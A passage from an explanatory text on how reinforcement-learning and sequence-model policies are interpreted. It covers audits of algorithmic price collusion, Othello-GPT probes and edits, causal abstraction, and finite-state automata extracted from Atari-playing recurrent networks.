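| Grim trigger, both | both low for good | 2 | yes |

The first two pairs respond identically, though only one is an equilibrium. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both punish a cut, and with them prices never return to their earlier level. So a return is consistent with punishment but doesn't show that it happened, and punishment can also occur without a return.

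A table of 225 entries is large enough to hold a rule that punishes price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by filling in two tables by hand. The first sets the Nash price if the rival's last price was below a threshold, and a high price otherwise. The second follows the same rule, but once it has set the Nash price, it keeps doing so. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, the first table punished for exactly those five periods and the second never stopped punishing. Neither table reacts to price rises, so their punishment is specific to price cuts, unlike the trained policies' responses.

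Another test in the audit is less informative. For each policy, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared its response to the rival's last price with the response that would earn the most in a single period, which rises steadily with the rival's price. The rank correlation averaged only 0.18. But a rule that starts a price war after any unusual price wouldn't match that response either, because it charges a high price after the rival's usual price and a low price after any other.

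### New partners

An agent that has learned to punish price cuts should presumably do so with any partner. Calvano and colleagues paired agents from different sessions and let them keep learning. The agents' profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Because the agents were still learning, the recovery doesn't show what their original policies contained.

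Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn turned learning off before pairing trained agents with new partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that in this experiment, which used a market with 20 prices, agents paired across sessions that differed only in their random numbers fell back to Nash prices on average. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn concluded that each agent had overfit to its training partner.

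Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this in the 15-price market with 2,000 random matchings, averaging over all 225 starting points. The index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a drop in price from about 1.78 to about 1.53. The index was about the same (0.138) when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

That last figure may seem puzzling, because two agents that didn't train together will stay at 1.78 forever if they start there and both their tables respond to a pair of 1.78s with 1.78. But that pair is only one of the 225 starting points. From nearly all the others, prices return to 1.78 only if the two tables' responses happen to lead there through other price pairs. The tables of agents that trained together do this, while those of other pairs mostly don't.

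Re-matching tests whether a policy behaves the same with different partners, and these policies clearly fail that test. The failure doesn't rule out that the response within the original pair was punishment. Two firms that enforced different agreed prices would each treat the other's price as a departure, and could also end up in a lasting price war.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also had the agents play scripted opponents. Against nine of these, the index averaged 0.155. One opponent played grim trigger and started at the cooperative price. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77 percent) undercut it within four periods, causing permanent punishment.

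Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. The agents could hardly have one, because until an agent undercuts, a grim-trigger opponent charges the same price as one that always cooperates, so the agent's input is the same in both cases. If the starting prices weren't the agent's usual ones, undercutting may just have been its normal response to an unusual pair of prices.

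### Does undercutting pay?

If a price war may follow any departure, deterrence depends on whether the war makes undercutting unprofitable. For a one-period cut, it usually does. In 946 of the 1,024 pairs in the audit (92 percent), the agent forced to cut its price lost profit overall. On average, it gained 0.035 in discounted profit at first and lost 0.208 later.

After a forced price cut, the agent goes back to its own table, which then usually gives a low price. A firm that wanted to undercut could instead choose the best price in every later period as well, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated what the agent could earn by doing so. Because the partner's policy is frozen, this is an ordinary decision problem with 225 states, which dynamic programming solves exactly. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average and by 93.7 percent at most. Only 124 of the 2,048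 agents could not have raised their profit this way, and only one pair consisted of two such agents.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very clever opponent could hardly exploit the trained algorithms. About half of their sessions passed their test for equilibrium at the usual prices, and the average loss from not playing the best response was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this test allowed the agent only one deviation in price, after which it followed its own table again. If so, both results can be correct, because a plan may need several unusual prices in a row to become profitable.

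Training explains part of the gap. The agents in the audit trained for a fixed time and restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under rules closer to the original ones, the average gain from the best plan was 10.4 percent. Five pairs are a small sample, and running the exact calculation on Calvano and colleagues' own 1,000 sessions would be a much better check.

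The original authors also have an argument that the audit leaves unanswered. In a later paper, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise, they distinguish genuine collusion from spurious collusion, in which prices are high only because the algorithms haven't learned that undercutting pays. They classify their 2020 results as genuine, partly because of the forced cuts and partly because the results depend on the weight the agents place on future profits. In the 2020 experiments, reducing the weight on the next period's profit from 0.95 to 0.35 lowered the profit gain from 85 to 16 percent. Agents with no memory of past prices also had only modest profit gains.

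This is good evidence that the high prices depend on how the agents respond to past prices. A mere failure to learn wouldn't obviously explain why short-sighted or memoryless agents are so much better at finding the competitive price. The audit kept the weight at 0.95 throughout, so it doesn't test this.

The two sets of results are consistent given what an agent experiences in training. Late in training, random choices mostly produce isolated price changes, which are unprofitable because of the partner's response. A plan that needs several unusual prices in a row almost never comes up. When 2 percent of choices are random, the chance that they produce one particular sequence of three prices is (0.02/15)³, or about one in 400 million. The partner's response therefore deters the deviations the agent tries, but the agent does not discover better ones. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso similarly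 describe the deterrence as incomplete.

### Neural networks in place of tables

Unlike a table, a neural network changes its response to nearby prices when it learns from one price, so it could come to treat "lower than usual" as a class of its own. Frick trained 100 pairs of agents with soft actor-critic, a method that uses neural networks and can choose any price within the range. Training lasted 50,000 periods, or about six years at one period an hour. Q-learning needs roughly one million periods, which would take over a century at the same rate.

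Frick then froze the policies and forced one agent to undercut for one period. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests, and Frick reports that the agents in these cases had learned to punish deviations and then return to cooperation. But after only 10,000 periods of training, when prices were still close to the Nash level, about 41 percent of cuts were already unprofitable. Undercutting gains almost nothing near the Nash price, so a cut can be unprofitable without any punishment. The 36 percent therefore doesn't measure how many policies punish. Evidence of punishment would have to come from the agents' responses themselves, including their response to a price rise. Frick leaves re-matching to future research.

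Profits in these simulations were also fairly low. The average profit gain was about 30 percent, while two firms pricing at random would have achieved 40 percent.

Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025), in *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found almost no punishment. They used DQN, the algorithm behind the 2013 Atari agents, in a market where costs can rise over time. They forced one agent to charge the Nash price in 50 runs, and the other agent lowered its price within five periods in only 2. In the other 48 it didn't adjust its price, so by the test of sensitivity those policies don't respond to a price cut. Profits were still about 30 percent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

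Tinoco and colleagues also froze a random pair of trained agents and put them in a new market, where profits stayed about the same. They don't say whether the two had trained together. If they hadn't, the result would still make sense, because a policy that doesn't respond to its rival's price has no response tailored to a particular partner. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and colleagues similarly found that high prices survived a change of partner when each agent's input was limited to its own last price.

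In a further variation, Frick tried an algorithm called PPO. Its agents reached profit gains of over 80 percent within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did. High prices can evidently occur whether agents respond to every departure or to none.

### The event and competition law

The Q-learning policies in the 15-price market respond when last period's prices differ from the two firms' usual prices. On average, their response depends little on whether a price went up or down, how large a cut was, or which firm departed from its usual price. Individual policies are more erratic, so a claim about one firm's algorithm would require testing that algorithm.

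The distinction matters in practice because Calvano and colleagues propose that competition authorities and courts obtain firms' pricing algorithms and test them in simulated markets. They write that competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, which these algorithms don't make. A forced price cut would be an obvious test. An authority that ran only this test would find apparent retaliation in nearly every pair of Q-learning agents, but it wouldn't learn whether the same agents also "retaliate" against price rises, or whether a better plan for undercutting would be profitable. The authority could force a price rise just as easily, and once the Q-table is frozen, it could calculate the best plan exactly.

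Sales data can't replace such tests. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by almost a third where nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. Customers there paid more whatever the reason, but the data contain only the prices the stations charged. Algorithms that punish undercutting could produce the same prices as algorithms that never try undercutting.

The reason for high prices affects the choice of remedy. If they depend on two policies that trained together, an authority could lower them by having one firm retrain its algorithm or by helping a new competitor enter. Algorithms that keep learning may raise prices again, as Calvano and colleagues' re-matched agents did within tens of thousands of periods. Competitors may also bring prices down without intervention. If the best plan for undercutting raises profit by 10 to 17 percent, a firm with a better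 algorithm has good reason to undercut its rival, though effective punishment would remove that reason.

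## Othello: black and white discs or my discs and yours

A neural network's internal activity is a long list of numbers without names. To find out what a network registers, researchers often search this activity for facts they can name, and the result can depend on the names they choose. In the best-known example, a network learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. A simple search for black and white discs failed, but an equally simple search for "my discs" and "your discs" succeeded.

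### A network that learned from lists of moves

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

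Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on records of Othello games. The network has the same design as GPT language models, but its vocabulary has only 60 "words", such as C5 or F4, one for each square except the four in the centre. It receives the moves so far and outputs a probability for every possible next move. Its input never includes the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours.

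Othello-GPT learned by predicting the next move in game records, not from reward. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so its training did not favour good moves over bad ones. It still has the form of a policy, since it turns a history of moves into probabilities over the next move.

On new games, the network's most probable move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

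A perfect predictor of legal moves must distinguish any two move sequences that lead to different legal moves, now or later in the game. Othello-GPT's accuracy therefore suggests that it distinguishes most boards, but doesn't show how it encodes them.

### What the probes found

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a fact from a network's internal activity while the network stays frozen. The probe received the 512 numbers that Othello-GPT computes at one of its eight layers after the latest move, and it classified each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the numbers for each class and outputs the class with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network with a hidden layer.

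A flexible probe might work out the board itself from traces of the moves, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Li and colleagues checked this by probing an untrained network, whose random weights still preserve some information about the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later probed the same trained network for "mine", "yours" and "empty" in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

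| Probe | Answers | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | see below | 0.4% |

The nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one on the untrained network, so it evidently wasn't computing the board on its own. Because the linear probe improved so little when the network was trained, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's encoding of the board was nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues showed that a closely related encoding is linear. Their probe was at most 37 percent accurate on an untrained network, but that figure is hard to use because always answering "empty" would be right about 53 percent of the time.

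### One square over three moves

The two vocabularies describe the same discs. Othello-GPT's games start with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. The table follows square D5 through three legal moves. "Mine" here means the colour of the player who moves next. (The opposite convention would swap "mine" and "yours" throughout.)

| Position | Next to move | D5 by colour | D5 by owner | Did D5 just flip? |
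|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white | yours | – |
| After Black plays C5 | White | black | yours | yes |
| After White plays C6 | Black | white | yours | yes |
| After Black plays F4 | White | white | mine | no |

As long as the players alternate, the colour of any disc on the board changes when it flips, and its owner label ("mine" or "yours" to the player about to move) changes when it doesn't. A move can only flip the opponent's discs, which are "yours" to the player making the move. After the move they have that player's colour, so they are still "yours" to the player who moves next. The discs that don't flip change label because the turn passes to the other player.

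A short calculation shows why a linear probe can find owners and miss colours. Suppose the network's activity contains a number r, which is +1 if the disc on D5 is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and a number p, which is +1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The disc is black when r and p are equal. A linear probe answers "black" when w₁r + w₂p + b is positive, for some fixed weights. The two black cases require

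w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0

and adding them gives b > 0. The two white cases require

w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

which gives b < 0. No weights satisfy both conditions. A probe for "mine" only needs r. The linear probe for colours still got about 80 percent right, probably because it could identify the empty squares, which depend only on which moves appear in the list.

### Editing the board inside the network

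An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Both groups therefore edited the network's activity during a game and recorded which moves it then predicted. (The Toybox experiments on Breakout and Amidar changed the game itself instead.)

Li and colleagues adjusted the activity in small steps until their nonlinear probe showed a different disc on one chosen square. Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition per layer to turn a disc from "yours" into "mine". They added the linear probe's direction for "mine" on that square.

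The score compares the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves. It counts the illegal moves among the network's N and the legal moves missing from them, so each mistake counts twice. The table gives Nanda and colleagues' average scores, mostly over 1,000 positions.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Nonlinear edit | Linear edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
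| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's owner after move 30 | 1.99 | not given | 0.11 |
| Undo a flip | 1.69 | not given | 0.49 |

A score of 0.10 means one wrong move in every 20 positions. The score also partly tests whether an edit changed only the intended square, because disturbing other squares would make the network miss legal moves elsewhere. Li and colleagues included boards that no legal game can reach, and there the edits reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could hardly have produced this result by memorising which moves follow familiar sequences.

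### Does the network react to a flip?

Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify which discs the latest move had flipped. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, was 97 percent. They then subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction for one flipped disc from the network's activations, to test whether the network would predict moves as if that disc had kept its colour.

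Subtracting the "flipped" direction removed about 71 percent of the errors, while changing a disc's owner removed 96 percent. So the direction matters, but it may not work as a record of flips. Because a disc that has just flipped is always "yours" to the next player, the "flipped" direction may overlap with the "yours" direction, and subtracting it may only make the disc less "yours". Editing only the part of the "flipped" direction that is independent of "yours" would test this.

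Even if the network keeps a record of flips, a perfect predictor's moves can't depend on it. Suppose the game in the table continues with White on F5 and Black on C7. The last move flips the disc on C6. If Black had instead played C7 third and F4 fifth, with White still on F5 in between, the final board would be the same, but the last move would have flipped E4. From then on, the same moves are legal in both games, so a perfect predictor has to treat them alike. The network can therefore use a flip to compute the board without its predictions depending on the flip as a separate event.

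### Discovery or rescue

Nanda and colleagues searched for black and white discs and failed, then searched for "my discs" and "your discs" and succeeded. This resembles the practice Chomsky criticised in Skinner, of finding a new stimulus for every response, but several facts make the result a discovery.

Anyone can compute the new labels from the rules and the number of moves played, without looking at the network, and the same definition applies to every square and every game. The change also gave the probe no extra freedom, since it is still linear and still has three possible answers. The failure with colours is part of the evidence, because it shows that linear probes on this network don't fit every sensible description of the board.

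Most importantly, the description led to predictions that could have failed. The probe learned from unedited games, so there was no guarantee that adding its directions would change the moves correctly. A different kind of evidence comes from the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves. Some of them use only every other move in the list, which makes sense if the network separates the current player's moves from the opponent's.

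In hindsight, the rules of Othello are also a reason to label discs "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so colour itself is irrelevant to the task.

Rescuing the claim about black and white discs would have meant narrowing it to the squares and stages of the game where the probe happened to do well, as with the ever narrower claims about the door opening.

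The original claim, that the network encodes black and white linearly, remains false. The broader claim that it encodes the board still holds, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two vocabularies. Nanda and colleagues compare this to finding a unit in a physics model whose activity equals the square of a distance. The unit could be described as a nonlinear encoding of distance or as a linear encoding of the squared distance that appears in Newton's law of gravity. They suggest that the natural description may be "in the eye of the beholder". The choice still matters for editing the network, because in Othello-GPT a fixed direction changes a disc's owner, while the direction that turns a disc black depends on whose turn it is.

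The owner labels don't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, which shouldn't happen if the network computed the board first and used it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network also uses simpler cues late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. The edits still worked at that stage, so the network probably uses both the board and the simpler cues.

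Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, argue that probes are prone to spurious correlations and tried to do without them. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's internal activity to another's. In some cases the match reached 99 percent, which they consider much stronger evidence that such models learn the board. The match does suggest that different designs arrive at similar encodings, but all the models received the same lists of moves, so some of the similarity could come from the lists. Nor does a match show that either model uses a board to choose its moves. The models were also worse at looking ahead. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1 percent of single predictions were illegal, but the rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

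### Causal abstraction

The edits to Othello-GPT are informal versions of a test that the theory of causal abstraction makes exact. The theory defines when a simple description, such as "keep track of who owns each disc, then find the legal moves", is true of a more detailed system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the description and the network as sets of variables with rules for computing them. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the description, and another, ω, translates interventions. The description is correct if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

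τ(network after i) = description after ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as intervening on the description.

One example is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It answers yes if the first pair of inputs and the second pair both match, or if neither pair does. The description has one variable for "the first pair matches" and another for "the second pair matches". A small neural network can do the same job. Two of its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both 0 if the first pair matches and otherwise differ. "The first pair matches" therefore corresponds to "these two units are equal".

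To test the description, a researcher can swap values between two runs:

1. Run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on 1, 0, 0, 0 and record the first pair's two units, which are 1 and 0.
3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite the two units with the recorded values.

Under the description, neither pair now counts as matching, so the answer should change to yes, and it does. Such a swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network's output agrees with the description.

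In larger networks, a variable is often spread over many units. Researchers then use an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activity in new coordinates, and swap those coordinates instead. Distributed alignment search trains the map so that the swaps have the effects the description predicts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Showing that also requires assigning each variable its own part of the network.

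### Maps that fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as lists of words or moves are.
- Different inputs produce different activity at every layer.
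- At every layer, some pattern of activity produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces its own pattern of activity. An unrestricted map can assign each pattern the value the algorithm would have computed for that input. After a swap, it can translate the result into a pattern that produces the required output. The map itself is then computing the algorithm, so we learn nothing from the swaps about how the network computes its output.

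The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost certainly satisfy the assumption about different inputs, if one ignores rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

Their experiments went further than the theorem. They used language models that had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. With a flexible map, the swaps agreed with a simple algorithm in 100 percent of cases, even for untrained models, which can't do the task. With a linear map, agreement was nearly perfect only after training. But the existence of a map doesn't guarantee that a search will find it. In a different task, agreement with an algorithm that stores its first input unchanged stayed near 50 percent, which they attributed to the limited capacity of their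 nonlinear map.

For Othello, this means that if the map is unrestricted, the network could be matched equally well to disc colours, disc owners or the variables that some other algorithm uses to find legal moves. The claim that the network encodes who owns each disc is therefore informative only if the map is restricted.

### How flexible may the map be?

Philosophers faced this problem long before neural networks. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if some map from its states reproduces the computation's steps, but later arguments convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues accept that looser maps may allow too many claims about what a system represents. They argue that the best way to study the question is through generalisation and prediction, which suggests testing whether a map found on some cases also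 works on others.

One of the experiments by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the flexible map did badly on the test. But in their main experiments, flexible maps generalised to new examples of the same kind, so a routine held-out test set isn't enough. The test must include new cases that a memorised map couldn't handle, such as Othello boards that no game can reach.

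They suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant facts linearly. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even this restriction can fail. For example, a language model might write "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, whatever the subject's gender. Adding a unit that records gender but has no outgoing connections would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

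Suppose this gender unit is −2 for "the man" and +2 for "the woman", and the value along the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The two subjects then have the coordinates (−2, −1) and (2, −1). A linear map can define a new coordinate along the diagonal between the two directions. Copying this coordinate from "the woman" to "the man" adds 2 to both numbers and gives (0, 1), so the model now writes "the man are". The swap makes gender seem to control the verb, although the gender unit affects nothing.

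In this toy example, ordinary sentences would expose the mistake, because the unedited model still writes "the woman is". But Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in real models too, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the swap test is necessary for a description to be correct, but not sufficient.

Distributed alignment search selects a map for producing the right outputs after a swap, so it can combine a direction that only carries information with one that only steers. The Othello result is less exposed to this problem because the probes were first trained to read boards, and Nanda and colleagues then used the same directions for their edits. If those directions had been inert, like the gender unit, the probes would still have been accurate, but the edits would have done nothing.

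### Matching the label to the evidence

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose sorting claims about a network's internals by the evidence behind them. An accurate probe supports the claim that one can read a fact from a layer. An edit supports the claim that changing the layer changes the output under the conditions tested. Neither establishes what would have happened in one particular case, or that a direction *is* the network's version of a human concept. *Position* adds that several descriptions usually fit the evidence equally well, and that only a new kind of interaction can separate them. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, but a magnet can distinguish them.

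Othello is an unusually favourable case by these standards because researchers can rerun the frozen network on the same game with a single edit, then use the rules to work out which moves are legal on the altered board. There are no equivalent rules for determining the correct output after someone edits a language model's "honesty" or "refusal".

Even published labels can be unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI system explain the parts of several language models and compared its explanations with those of human experts. Some disagreements came from problems with the experts' labels. One attention head had the published label "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. In 150 samples of general text, that token received the most attention only 42 percent of the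 time. The label came from work on one narrow task and may still be right for that task, but it is misleading as a general name for the head.

The same check would be useful for Othello-GPT's attention heads. Nanda and colleagues write that some heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, and give two examples. Counting how often each head does so over many games would show how consistently it fits that description. Games in which a player must pass would be particularly informative, because the players' moves then stop alternating, and attending to every other move is no longer the same as attending to one player's moves.

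## Recurrent game players: reading the events off the policy itself

In most of the cases so far, somebody named an event, such as a tunnel or a price cut, and researchers then tested whether a policy responds to it. One can also start from the policy, find out which differences in its input affect it, and then look for names. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) does this for networks that play Atari games by turning a recurrent network into a finite automaton. The automaton resembles the reward machine of the mining task, except that its states come from a trained network instead of a programmer.

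### From a network to an automaton

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its memory, from one step to the next. At each step it computes a second list, the features, from the current screen. It combines the two lists into a new memory, which determines the action. The numbers vary continuously, so the network has no obvious set of states to count. Koul and colleagues create one in five steps:

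1. *Compress.* They run the trained network and record its memories and features. They then train two small networks to turn each list into a code whose entries are only −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild the list from the code.
2. *Insert.* They place the two small networks inside the original one, so that everything it remembers or receives passes through a code.
3. *Fine-tune.* The rebuilt lists are slightly wrong, so where performance drops they train the modified network to match the original's action probabilities.
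4. *Record.* They run the modified network and write down every transition: the old memory code, the screen code, the new memory code and the action. Each memory code becomes a state, and each screen code becomes an input symbol.
5. *Merge.* A standard algorithm merges states that lead to the same actions now and after every further sequence of inputs, which is the criterion behind the policy's partition. Input symbols with identical effects merge too.

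The remaining input symbols are candidates for events, because the automaton treats all screens with the same symbol alike.

### A three-state automaton by hand

Koul and colleagues first used tasks for which they knew the correct automaton. In one, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to accept it if it consists of "10" repeated zero or more times. The extracted automaton had 13 or 14 states before merging, depending on the code's length, and 3 afterwards.

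An invented version with five states shows how the merging works. It starts in state A.

| State | Action | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | accept | E | B |
| B | reject | C | E |
| C | accept | E | D |
| D | reject | A | E |
| E | reject | E | E |

We first group the states by action, which gives {A, C} and {B, D, E}. After a 0, B and D move to accepting states but E doesn't, so we split E off, leaving {A, C}, {B, D} and {E}. Within each group, the same input always leads to the same group, so no further split is necessary and three states remain.

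All three can be described in words. In {A, C}, the string so far consists of complete pairs. In {B, D}, a pair has begun but is missing its 0. In E, the pattern is permanently broken.

The inputs are harder to name. "The agent reacts to a 0" is a poor description, because a 0 completes a pair in {B, D}, breaks the pattern in {A, C} and changes nothing in E. A better name for the event that breaks the pattern is "the same symbol twice in a row". This covers every case except a 0 at the very start, and that one too if we imagine a 0 before the string. The event involves two successive inputs, so nobody could find it by sorting single inputs into classes.

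For six of the seven string tasks, extraction with at least one code length produced the smallest correct automaton, which had two to five states depending on the task. In the seventh, the network has to check whether the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is a multiple of three. Three states are enough for this, but the extracted automata had 11 and 12. The network was only 99 percent accurate, so some of the extra states may reflect its errors.

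### Sizes and scores

Koul and colleagues also built three tasks with a hidden mode that changes over time. The agent receives a number between 0 and 1 at each step and has to choose the action that matches the mode. In Amnesia, the current number reveals the mode. In Blind, the numbers are uninformative and the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, the number is informative only when a new mode begins, so the agent has to use the number and count steps. The table gives the range over four combinations of code lengths, for these tasks and for six Atari games.

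| Task | States before merging | States after | Input symbols after | Network's score | Automaton's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 6–7 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Blind | 12–13 | 10 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Tracker | 23–91 | 10–50 | 4 | 100% | 98–100% |
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 | 100 | 97–100 |
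| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 | 773 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |

(For Blind, the table leaves out a printed value of 5 states before merging. It must be an error, because merging can't add states.)

The four input symbols in Amnesia are easy to name because each stands for one quarter of the range from 0 to 1. Koul and colleagues did not try to name the symbols for the Atari games.

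In Breakout, the automaton loses about half the score because it is missing one event. After clearing the first board, the player must press the fire button to continue. The original network evidently learned this, but the compressed one doesn't press the button and runs out of time. Cleared boards are so rare in the recorded games that the compression reproduced them badly. An automaton can therefore lack an event that matters a great deal to the policy.

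### Policies for which nothing on the screen is an event

The Freeway automaton has a single state, in which the chicken always moves up. Cars never change the automaton's actions, though somebody watching might say that it waits for gaps between them. Cars can still change its score by hitting the chicken, so a drop in score after an experimenter alters the traffic is not enough to show that a policy reacts to cars.

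In Bowling, the automaton runs through an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop. It has 24 to 33 states but only one input symbol, so its state depends only on the number of steps so far. Koul and colleagues note that this isn't obvious from watching the agent play.

Pong appeared to be the opposite case, but a later study found that the agent does not react to the screen at every step. The automaton had suggested that it does, because each input symbol leads to the same state whatever the current state is. This makes the automaton a list of rules from screens to actions, with no need for memory.

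### Odd and even rounds in Pong

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the merged automata nearly impossible to interpret, because people often see no relation between screens that lead to the same state. The team therefore went back to the unmerged automata and shortened them only for display, for example by drawing a long stretch without branches as one arrow. This left the "decision points", the states from which the next state depends on the screen.

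A Pong automaton with 384 states had one decision point left after this. The agent reached it once per round and then entered one of three loops. To find out what determined the choice, Danesh and colleagues took a screen from each of two branches and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the difference between the codes. The ball and the tips of the paddles contributed most.

The two screens were almost identical, but the ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and this difference determined the loop. Someone who saw only that map would probably conclude that the agent compares the ball's position with the paddles.

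Danesh and colleagues then tested whether such choices affected the score. At each decision point, their program removed the least-used branch, sent the policy down the most-used one instead, and replayed the game. If the score didn't drop, the program kept the change. In all seven Atari games they studied, this eliminated every decision point without lowering the score. One Space Invaders automaton went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. The result was the same for agents trained with another algorithm, R2D2. Those agents scored over 380,000 in Seaquest, compared with 2,580 for the original agents.

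This shows that the agents didn't need the screen to get these scores. Removing a branch produces a different policy, though, so the original policies may still have used it. The original Pong policy responded to the difference between odd and even rounds, so it passes a test of sensitivity to an event that no player would care about. Danesh and colleagues compare the policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an even number.

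The games were also deterministic, so replaying the actions from a run would always reproduce its score. The agents might need the screen once the game varied. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, different episodes shared few states, and they could not obtain a readable automaton. They suggest that either the method is inadequate or the policies store many separate sequences and select the nearest one.

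### What the recorded games leave out

The odd-even event depends on the compression. With shorter codes, the Pong automaton had no decision points, presumably because both starting positions got the same code. In Space Invaders, the shorter codes gave 102 decision points and the longer ones 35. In each game, both code lengths gave the same score, so we can't use the score to judge which automaton describes the policy better.

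An automaton without decision points is also only weak evidence that a policy ignores what happens in the game. The Boxing automata had no decision points even before pruning, but one of them had 1,274 states and 1,270 input symbols, almost one new screen for every state. If the game runs the same way each time, the policy never received a different screen in the same state, so the record can't show how it would have responded.

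Merging hides this problem. The algorithm Koul and colleagues used was designed for tables with missing entries, and it can fill a gap in whichever way allows more merging. Suppose a game always shows frames 1 to 6 in order, and the policy's actions are stay, up, up, down, stay, down. The record is a single path. Because each frame occurs only once, nothing prevents the algorithm from merging all states with the same action, which gives three states and three input classes:

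| Input class | Next action |
|---|---|
| Frames 1 and 5 | stay |
| Frames 2 and 3 | up |
| Frames 4 and 6 | down |

A policy that only counts steps would produce the same record, even though the record looks like the work of a policy that checks the screen at every step and needs no memory. Frames 1 and 5 may have nothing in common except the response, and inventing a name for their class would repeat the mistake Chomsky saw in Skinner's account of the painting.

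The published figures fit this explanation. The Boxing automaton that had no decision points before merging had 19 states afterwards, all of them decision points. The Pong automaton with shorter codes also had none before merging, and afterwards all three of its states were decision points. Koul and colleagues' memoryless Pong policy may have arisen in the same way.

One could settle whether the policy only counts steps by replacing the screen in the middle of a game with one from another moment and recording what the network does next. If it only counts steps, the replacement would not change its actions.

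### Classes with and without names

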